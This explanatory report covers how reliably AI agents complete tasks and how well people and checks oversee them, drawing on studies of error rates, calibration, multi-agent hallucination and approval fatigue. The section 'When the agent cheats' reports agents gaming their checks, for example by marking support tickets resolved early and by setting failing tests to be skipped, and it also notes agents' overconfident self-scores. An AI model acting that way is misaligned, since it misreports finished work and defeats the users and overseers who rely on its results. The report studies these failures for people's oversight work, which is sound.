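### Finding the step where an error began

A user who discovers that policy B excludes floods would want to know where the run went wrong. They could give the trace to another model and ask it to find the step where the error occurred. Liu, Yang and colleagues tested 13 models this way. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the step in 41.1% of the runs with wrong answers, compared with 8.7% for random guessing.

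On average, the five commercial models found the right step for 54.9% of reasoning errors, but only 34.6% of retrieval errors, 26.9% of planning errors and 11.6% of tool-use errors. A reasoning error is often visible in the trace, like the wrong multiplication of $39 by 12. To find a tool-use error, the model has to work out the state of the agent's environment, and if the agent omitted a call it should have made, the trace has no record of it.

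Longer traces were harder as well. GPT-5 found the right step in 40.3% of runs with up to five steps and in 23.9% of those with eleven or more. When it read the trace one step at a time and stopped at the first error, its overall accuracy rose from 32.7% to 42.7%, but it had to process more than three times as much text.

The test was harder than ordinary use in one respect, because the researchers first had four models judge every run and discarded the runs on which all four agreed. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the four, so the test left out many runs that would have been easy for them. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

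People found the task difficult too. The human annotators, who had the correct answers and model-written solutions to help them, initially agreed on the faulty step 77.9% of the time, compared with 98.9% on whether the final answer was wrong. Someone buying insurance has no answer key, so even the easier task of judging the final answer takes work.

### How small error rates add up

An agent that rarely makes a mistake on any one step can still fail often on long tasks. Let e be the chance of an error at each step, r the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs, and n the number of steps. If the steps are independent and any unrepaired error spoils the result, then

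chance of success = (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps (e = 1%) and repairs none of them, a run of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If it repairs 80% of its errors, 0.2% of steps end in a lasting error, and the chance of success rises to 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 82%.

| Steps | No repairs | 80% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 98% |
| 50 | 61% | 90% |
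| 100 | 37% | 82% |

A user who wants a 95% chance that a 100-step run succeeds needs an agent that leaves an uncorrected error in only about one step in 2,000. An agent with a 1% error rate would have to repair about 95% of its mistakes to reach that level. Shortening the run also helps. Without repairing any mistakes, the same agent would have a 95% chance of completing a five-step run successfully.

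Real runs depart from these assumptions in several ways. Some tasks are harder than others, and an average error rate doesn't show this. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and errs in 2% of steps on the other half, for an average error rate of 1%. Over 100 steps, it succeeds every time on the easy tasks but only 13% of the time on the hard ones. Its overall success rate is 57%, compared with 37% if every step had a 1% chance of error. A user with an unusual request, such as flood cover within an ordinary home policy, could have one of the hard tasks.

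Repairs may not be independent either. If a second check caught 80% of the errors that the first one missed, the chance of success over 100 steps would rise from 82% to 96%. But the errors that survive the first check may be the ones the agent can't recognise. An agent that believes "water damage" includes floods will reach the same conclusion when it rereads the policy. In the worst case, the second check catches nothing and the chance of success stays at 82%. A check that uses different information, such as a call to the insurer, is more likely to find the mistake.

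A run stops being error-free at its first mistake, so any further errors which that mistake causes don't change the chance of an error-free run shown in the table. They do make repair harder. If the agent misreads the flood clause in step 2 and realises it in step 9, it also has to reconsider the comparison it made in between and perhaps cancel a purchase.

The assumption that every lasting error spoils the result is too pessimistic for many tasks. The agent could get an insurer's opening hours wrong and still buy the right policy. But the error rate may rise during a long run, because the agent has more text to keep track of. The table is therefore best read as a warning about long runs, and a user who needs an actual success rate has to measure it on whole tasks.

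### Errors passed between agents

Some systems divide a task among several agents. One might read the policies and send its findings to another that makes the purchase. The second agent could catch the first one's mistakes, or it could accept them and add its own.

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to false claims in 500 such chains, half with two agents and half with three. The agents ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 or LLaMA-3-70B and answered questions on ten subjects, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each agent after the first received the original question and all the earlier answers, and wrote a new answer. The researchers split each answer into individual claims and gave the answer a hallucination score between 0 and 1, based on comparison with reference facts and on a language model's judgement.

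The score fell along the chain. With three agents it went from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, and with two agents from 0.413 to 0.345. The researchers also matched claims in each answer to claims in the next one to see what had become of them:

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| The next agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| A false claim stayed as it was | 21.3% |
| A false claim became weaker | 19.4% |
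| The next agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| A false claim became worse | 7.3% |
| A true claim became unsupported or disappeared needlessly | 3.8% |
| The claim changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Correction was almost five times as common as amplification. Amplification also became rarer along the chain, falling from 8.9% between the first and second agents to 5.6% between the second and third. Mistakes therefore snowballed less than one might fear.

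But the answers did not become more accurate overall. In the three-agent chains, factual accuracy slipped from 0.789 to 0.769 while the hallucination score also fell. Jamshidi and colleagues explain that later agents sometimes removed valid details or replaced specific statements with safer, less informative ones. An insurance agent that changed the false claim "policy B covers flooding" to "policy B covers some kinds of water damage" would remove the error, but the user still wouldn't know whether the policy covers flooding.

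The order of the models also mattered. Three-agent chains that ended with LLaMA-3-70B had the lowest final hallucination scores, 0.263 and 0.271. Those that ended with GPT-5.3 had the highest, 0.326 and 0.338, but also had higher factual accuracy, about 0.79 compared with 0.77. A single agent that could consult retrieved documents reached an accuracy of 0.815, higher than any of these chains. For a question with a checkable answer, giving one agent the right document may help more than having two more agents review its answer.

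The experiment probably shows agents in a favourable setting. They only wrote text, so a false claim did no damage before the next agent could correct it. If the first agent in a chain pays for policy B, a correction by the second comes too late to prevent the purchase. The later models also already knew a lot about the subjects. A purchasing agent that receives only the sentence "policy B covers flooding" has little to check it against unless it also gets the policy. The study's design included chains with deliberately planted errors, which would show more directly how long a false claim survives, but the paper gives no separate results for them.

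### When the agent cheats

An agent can also fail the user without being mistaken about anything, by cheating, which means taking a shortcut that passes the check on its work but doesn't achieve the purpose of the task. The "deceptive optimization" complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected describe such cheating. One user measured a customer support agent by how quickly it resolved tickets, and it learned to mark them as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed. Another asked an agent to make failing software tests pass, and it set the tests to be skipped.

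Such complaints made up only 1.9% of the reported failures, and 4 of the 17 survey participants asked about this behaviour had experienced it. Both numbers could be too low, because users can mistake a successful shortcut for a properly completed task.

Error and cheating call for different remedies. An agent that mistakes water damage cover for flood cover may do better with the full policy document or a clearer request. An agent that has learned to satisfy the check may already have the information it needs, so more won't necessarily help. The check has to match what the user wants more closely. If the insurance service counts a run as successful whenever the agent buys a policy for $450 or less, an agent can pass by buying one that excludes floods. Requiring the clause that grants flood cover as well would make this harder.

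The agent might have guessed the 2019 roof date to fill in a missing detail, or it might have tried several dates until the quote fell below $450. It can be hard to tell which happened from a single run, because the completed form and the policy would look the same in both cases. A trace that included every quote request would show any repeated attempts.

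## Measuring an agent's reliability

The most obvious measure of an agent's reliability is how often it completes whole tasks correctly, but agents with the same success rate can differ greatly in how consistently they solve a given task. Suppose agent A always solves 80% of tasks and always fails the other 20%, while agent B has an 80% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If each attempts every task five times, A succeeds all five times on 80% of the tasks, while B does so on about 33% (0.8⁵).

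A user can trust A further because its past results on a task predict its future ones. If A has renewed a policy correctly once, it will do so again, and the user can take over the tasks it fails. B still has a 20% chance of failing its next renewal after getting one right, so no task is safe to hand over to it. But on a task that neither agent has tried, A and B are equally risky.

B is better when the user can easily check the results and try again. It has a 99.97% chance of solving any given task at least once in five attempts, while A only ever solves the same four tasks in five. Real agents differ in a similar way, but less sharply. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, GPT-6 Astra earned full credit in all five runs on 15 tasks, compared with 9 for Claude Opus 5.5. But Opus earned full credit at least once on 47 tasks, compared with 36 for Astra. Opus may suit a programmer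 who can discard bad attempts, while Astra's consistency matters more when the agent is making a purchase.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, identified four dimensions of reliability by looking at how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge it. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes when conditions change. Predictability is whether the agent's confidence indicates when it will fail. They define safety narrowly, as how much harm the agent's failures do. They measure these dimensions with twelve metrics, each running from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

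The metric that separates A from B is outcome consistency:

C = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the fraction of an agent's runs on a task that succeed. For agent A, p is either 1 or 0 on each task, so every task contributes 1 and C = 1. For agent B, p is 0.8 on every task, so C = 0.6² = 0.36.

An agent that always fails also has a consistency of 1, so the metric means little without the success rate. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the group's results, the least accurate agent succeeds on 16.7% of tasks and has an outcome consistency of 0.80, mostly because it keeps failing the same tasks. Using few runs also overstates an agent's consistency. With five runs per task, B would succeed every time on a third of the tasks by luck, and its measured consistency would average about 0.49 instead of 0.36.

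Other consistency metrics compare the actions an agent takes, their order, and the time and money it spends. The robustness score is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that solves 80% of tasks as originally worded and 60% after rewording scores 0.75.

The safety score is

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations)

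A violation means breaking a rule such as "check the customer's identity first", and its severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities could hide a rare disaster. But the safety score has a similar weakness, since an agent that does serious harm in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, the same as one that does moderate harm in 2%. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes keeping all the metrics separate and setting minimum results before testing begins.

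### Calibration and discrimination

Predictability concerns the confidence an agent states, such as "I am 90% sure that policy B covers flooding". To measure confidence calibration, or how closely this confidence matches the rate of being right, researchers group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate:

calibration error = sum over groups of (n/N) × |success rate − average confidence|

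In this formula, n is the number of answers in the group and N is the total number of answers. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on 50 answers and gets 35 (70%) right, then states 60% confidence on another 50 and gets 30 (60%) right. Its confidence is off by 20 percentage points in the first group and matches its accuracy in the second, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

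Discrimination is the ability of confidence scores to separate successes from failures. It compares every success with every failure:

discrimination = (pairs where the success has higher confidence + half of the tied pairs) / all pairs

A value of 1 means that every success has higher confidence than every failure, and 0.5 is what random scores would achieve.

The Brier score reflects both qualities:

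Brier score = average over all tasks of (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A lower score is better, although Rabanser and colleagues subtract the score from 1 so that higher is better, as with their other metrics. An agent gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of success.

The table compares three agents that each succeed on 80% of tasks.

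| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on every task | 0 | 0.5 | 0.16 |
| 60% on successes, 40% on failures | 0.40 | 1 | 0.16 |
| 95% on successes, 30% on failures | 0.10 | 1 | 0.02 |

The agent that always states 80% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user choose which tasks to check. The agent that states 60% or 40% is badly calibrated, yet a user who knew its habits could catch every failure by checking only the tasks at 40%. Both have the same Brier score, so the user could not tell from that score alone which agent they had.

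### Two years of models on two benchmarks

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026:

- OpenAI: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 in two settings, and GPT-5.5
- Google: Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- Anthropic: Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

The agents worked on 165 tasks from GAIA, which involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. They also handled requests from simulated airline customers in τ-bench (tau-bench). Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton group used the remaining 26. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random, and asked the agents to rate their confidence after finishing.

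Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Most agents handled tool failures well, but rewording a request still caused some of them to fail.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse. In the tracker's combined results, the most accurate agent succeeds on 80% of tasks, but its discrimination is only 0.54, so its confidence is almost useless for identifying which tasks it failed.

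On τ-bench, the newest models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. The most common violation was a wrong amount, such as an incorrect charge or refund, so a user who lets an agent buy insurance has reason to check the premium as well as the flood clause.

These results come from two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and a language model judged the violations. Where possible, the researchers also turned off the random sampling models normally use to generate text, so agents in ordinary use may be less consistent.

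One objection to measuring reliability separately is that a sufficiently capable agent would also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails, but argue that current agents are far from that point. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) partly supports the objection. It applied several of the same metrics to five OpenAI coding agents, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and found that the more accurate ones were also more consistent. However, the agents' confidence still distinguished poorly between right and wrong answers.

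### Consistency in the newest models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 more recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. On a single try, the top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly. When passing a family required answering all four variants correctly four times each, the top five passed an average of 86% of families.

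Small differences between models on single tries became large under this stricter test. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries but 29.4 points behind on whole families, where Astra led with 92.4%. With its 2.2% error rate, Astra would have passed only about 70% of families if its errors had fallen at random. It did better because its errors were concentrated on the same questions, like agent A's. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got right only some of the time.

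The exam probably overstates how often models fail on ordinary easy questions, because its writers kept only questions that at least one model had answered wrong. Individual people answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but they did not have to repeat their answers 16 times. Most of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters less for an agent reading a policy document. On text-only questions, the top nine models passed between 83% and 97% of families.

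The gap between an agent's success rate and the share of tasks it completes every time is wider on longer tasks that use tools. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, gave agents 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim, and ran each task 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of runs and completed 47.5% of tasks in all 20 runs. Kimi K3's success rate was nine points lower, at 57.4%, but it completed only 17.6% of tasks in all 20 runs.

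Requiring consistency can reverse a ranking. In *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 44% of single attempts and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 28%. But Gemini had an 18% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, compared with 13% for Astra.

### What stated confidence is worth

If an agent's stated confidence were accurate, it would be an easy way to tell which results need checking. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had three models attempt 100 programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026). A second agent using the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. In another version, the researchers told the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating.

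| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Discrimination | Discrimination after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident, and their estimates were almost as high for failures as for successes. Looking for bugs lowered the estimates. For GPT-5.2-Codex, they fell by about the same amount on good and bad solutions, which improved its calibration but not its ability to tell the two apart. The other two models seemed to get better at spotting failures, although with 100 tasks this could be chance.

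Newer models differ in whether they overestimate or underestimate their own performance. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Claude Fable 5's confidence was close to its accuracy on the easier version of the test. *AgentTime* (2026) found that Sol sometimes gave itself scores in the mid-90s for programming work that scored below 50%, while Claude Opus 5 usually underestimated its score by more than 10 points.

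A user can correct for a consistent bias by comparing an agent's past confidence with its results. If answers given with 95% confidence have been right 80% of the time, the user can read "95%" as 80%. But as *Last Step Matters* (2026) points out, a correction that keeps the answers in the same order of confidence doesn't change discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the agent says 95% about everything, the user still won't know which policy to check.

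Training may help with part of this problem. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent trained with rewards for confidence that matched its results. It got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at recognising which attempts at the same task would fail. That would help with an agent like A, whose failures depend on the task, but not with one like B.

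### Agreement between repeated runs

Disagreement between repeated runs can also point to errors, as disagreement between two answers did in Kalai and colleagues' check. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) compared this signal with stated confidence on 100 questions that required combining facts from several documents. Across three models, agreement between runs had a discrimination of 0.65 to 0.74, compared with 0.48 to 0.55 for stated confidence.

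On a larger set of 200 questions, Mehta had agents answer only when three runs agreed. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 79.6% to 88.1%, but it answered only 55% of the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 70B also reached 87% to 88%, while Gemini 3 Pro gained about one point. Always giving the majority answer from three runs added at most two points for any model. Agents often made the same early mistake in every run, so the majority answer was wrong.

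An agent can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly, so agreement between runs doesn't prove that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested GPT-4.1 on hard science questions, asking each one 50 times. For 77% of the questions, at least 80% of the answers agreed, but the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those questions. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but a newer agent could also repeat a mistake if every run relied on the same misleading comparison site.

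*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) distinguishes finding likely errors from fixing them. In one test with a small model, agreement across reworded prompts separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (discrimination of 0.99). But using this measure to trigger a new answer changed no outcomes and took more than four times as many model calls. Sethi's larger comparison had too few initial errors to show whether such a check can work. For the insurance purchase, the user could have the agent repeat the research three times before paying, and read the policy themselves if the answers differ.

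### What a track record proves

A user who has worked with an agent for a while can also judge it by its record. Suppose it has completed n comparable tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is f and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 60 tasks without a failure, the upper bound is about 5%, and after 300 it is about 1%. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates that after ten tasks without a failure, the upper bound is still 25.9%. This limit is cautious, and a best guess would be lower. If every failure rate was equally plausible at the start, the chance of failure on the eleventh task is 1 in 12, or about 8%.

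Each failure means that the user needs more runs to show that an agent is reliable. According to *CORE-RL* (2026), showing with 90% confidence that a failure rate is below 5% takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two.

A count of the agent's successes should include only tasks whose results the user has checked. Ten insurance purchases without a complaint should not be counted as ten successes if nobody has read the policies' exclusions. The user's corrections can also distort the record. If the user rejects the agent's bad choices before it pays, the list of completed purchases reflects the judgment of both, and the agent might do worse alone.

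Few people buy enough insurance to build a useful record, since 60 purchases would take 60 years at one policy a year. The user would have to count other tasks or rely on other people's results. Both are weaker evidence, because the bound applies only to tasks like those in the record. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 69% of runs on retail tasks but only 8% on car insurance tasks. Sixty successful phone case orders are therefore weak evidence that an agent can choose a home insurance policy.

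A new model version also weakens the record, because the earlier results came from a different system. Newer models are often better, but not on every task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 47% of runs on the car insurance tasks, compared with 63% for the older GPT-5.4. After an update, the old record still gives the user some idea of what to expect, but the count of tasks used in the 3/n bound restarts at zero.

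## How people grant autonomy and what they catch

Most users adjust what an agent may do as they use it, rather than working out its failure rate first. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes this pattern among users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which at the time asked permission before each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

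Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops.

### Better supervision or complacency

Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently. New users who approve every action can stop a bad one by refusing permission, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. Results inside the company fit this explanation. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude itself judged whether the tasks had succeeded.

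The same figures could indicate complacency. Users who turn on automatic approval no longer see each action in advance, and experienced users still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts the finding less favourably, saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Anthropic also looked at agents customers had built on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot.

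Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in to give missing technical context or corrections 32% of the time, and because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time. Some had enough help already or wanted to do the next step themselves.

To choose between the two explanations, we would need to know how many mistakes the agent made and how many of them users let through. Suppose every interruption caught a mistake, and the agent went wrong in 10% of new users' turns. New users would catch half of the mistakes by interrupting 5% of turns. If experienced users gave the agent harder tasks and it went wrong in 20% of their turns, they would catch only 45% of the mistakes, even though they interrupted 9% of turns.

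Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, and that the default settings push new users towards approving each action. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, since those who disliked it had less reason to continue. Programming is also unusually easy to supervise, because a programmer can run the code and see whether it works, while someone choosing an insurance policy can't test it in advance.

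### Approving a dangerous command

Before Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for Claude Code's individual and team plans in August 2026, it planted a mistake to count how many people would miss it. In auto mode, an automated check reviews each action instead of the user, and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on programming tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

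The published totals imply this breakdown:

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed, or about 5%. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might pay more attention if the check sent them only a few doubtful cases, but the experiment didn't test that.

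Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on, from about 17% of those that came early to about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The check's performance stayed the same. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since most testers approved the command even early in a session.

In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's requests for single actions and 39% of the plans it proposes. Most single actions are harmless, so a low rejection rate doesn't in itself mean that oversight is failing. People also reject plans because they prefer another approach, not only because they notice errors. Still, a plan gives the user something to disagree with. A user who has to approve every page the insurance agent opens and every field it fills in may be clicking automatically by the time it pays. A single request to approve "buy policy B for $440, with flood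 cover" would at least show them the important claim.

The comparison between people and the check warrants caution. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if customers let it work for longer. The testers had no projects of their own to protect, and each saw only one planted command, so people guarding their own files may catch more than 13.6%. Anthropic also gives no false alarm rate for the experiment, which matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught all the planted ones.

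Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is also weak. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. An independent evaluation in 2026 found that the automated check missed far more on ambiguous tasks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

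The check also looks for a particular kind of problem, and could stop an agent from deleting files or sending private data to a stranger. It would be unlikely to block the purchase of policy B, even if the policy excluded floods, because the user asked for that purchase.

### Work that looks finished

Many mistakes are less obvious than a dangerous command. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people catch them. In the study, 36 people completed six short programming tasks with an agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a visible defect that made the supplied tests fail, with a comment explaining the problem. In the last two, it had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the tests. The instructions included a warning that the tests covered only basic functions.

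Participants readily identified the visible defects, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 silent ones (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained, they still rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect.

Most participants did try to check the code. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far they got:

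| Stage | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects without following this path. The largest drop-off was between doing some checking and checking something relevant. In one task, the code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its code would not necessarily expose this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

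Someone checking the insurance purchase could make a similar mistake. They might confirm that the address, premium and start date are correct and feel they have checked carefully, but miss the flood exclusion, the only detail that would reveal the problem.

People who knew more about programming fixed more of the silent defects, with beginners fixing 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The rate also depended heavily on the defect, ranging from 8% in one task to 75% in another, so the overall rate of 39% may not apply to other kinds of work.

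Experts can miss serious errors too. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a technology company 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave their jobs. The data didn't include who had left, so participants and their agent had to invent a substitute. The agent tended to build this substitute from the same data it then used to make predictions. For instance, if the agent assumes that people who attend few meetings have left, and then predicts departures from meeting attendance, the model will look almost perfect but provide no information about who actually leaves.

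Of the 15 participants who produced a model, 11 submitted one with this flaw, and none of the 11 noticed it. Four of the 11 were data science experts. One expert handed the work to several agents and ran out of time before reviewing the result. On average, experts could explain more about their models than novices could, but three of the eight experts scored zero for understanding.

People who understood their work better finished less of it. Their submissions were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for those with low understanding. The deadline was short, so checking the agent's work left less time to finish the task. The participants were a small group from one company, and people with more time might not face such a sharp trade-off.

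### Which interventions help

An intervention improves reliance if people reject more bad work without rejecting more good work. An intervention that only makes people more suspicious will reduce overreliance but increase underreliance, and one that only reassures them will do the opposite.

Showing people their own mistakes may improve reliance. In the silent defects study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three. The share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to check, but they recognised more of the defects. Their average confidence stayed almost the same, so measuring confidence alone would have missed the improvement. The study had no comparison group without feedback, so practice could explain part of the gain. One participant also said the results had made them suspect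 a trap.

A visible failure seems to make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If the effect is real, a user who sees an agent make an obvious mistake on one booking will be little more careful several bookings later.

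Better displays of the agent's work have had mixed results. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and shows its steps. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six cases the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it couldn't find the real one. Three people noticed the estimate, but none of them got the correct answer.

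The second study compared three ways of summarising a run. People identified 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the three displays, so these rates aren't strictly comparable. People who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable. An agent can follow a sensible plan, such as comparing three insurance sites and then reading the policy, and still misread the exclusions.

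For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the relevant parts of the trace. They compared it with a version of the usual display:

| | Usual display | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Judgements that were correct | 73% | 77% |
| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

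The reported figures imply that people caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. The small gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected with the usual display. The new interface seemed to save time, but it didn't help people catch more errors, and it made them more confident in the wrong answers they missed. With 12 participants, the estimates are imprecise.

The green check marks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's trace indicated that it was, even if the trace was wrong. For policy B, the user might see a green mark beside "covers flooding" because the agent misread the policy.

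Asking the agent to review its own work has the same weakness. Two participants in Ma and colleagues' study did this, one by having agents criticise each other. Both submitted complete work, but neither caught the flaw in their model.

### How trust carries over between tasks

People often use one agent for many kinds of work, so what they expect of it on a new task depends partly on how it did on the last one. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) measured this in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, using 240 people and a simulated AI system. The system was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. Participants did ten rounds of each task, in varying order. In every round they chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and estimated the chance that the AI would be right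 next time.

People's estimates partly carried over from one task to the next. A person who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher started the next with one about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That seems too strict, since success at one task can be evidence about another when the same system does both. But carry-over can also mislead users badly. In Li and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse on car insurance tasks than on retail tasks, so a user who had only seen it handle shopping would expect far too much of it on insurance.

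Carry-over would matter less if people corrected their estimates quickly, but they didn't. The researchers compared them with an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. After each answer, the ideal learner's estimate changes by

(f − b)/(n₀ + t)

Here b is the current estimate, f is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of answers seen so far in the task, including the latest. The number n₀ represents how firmly the person held their initial belief, measured in imaginary earlier answers. Biswas and colleagues worked out n₀ by asking participants how their estimate would change if the next answer were right, and if it were wrong.

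Suppose a user thinks an agent is right 80% of the time and holds this belief as firmly as if they had already seen nine answers. If the first answer is wrong, the estimate should fall by 0.8/10, or 8 percentage points, to 72%. Participants changed their estimates by only about half as much as they should have, so a typical person's estimate would fall to about 76%. They learned this slowly even though they saw the correct answer every time, whereas someone who buys insurance through an agent may get no feedback for years.

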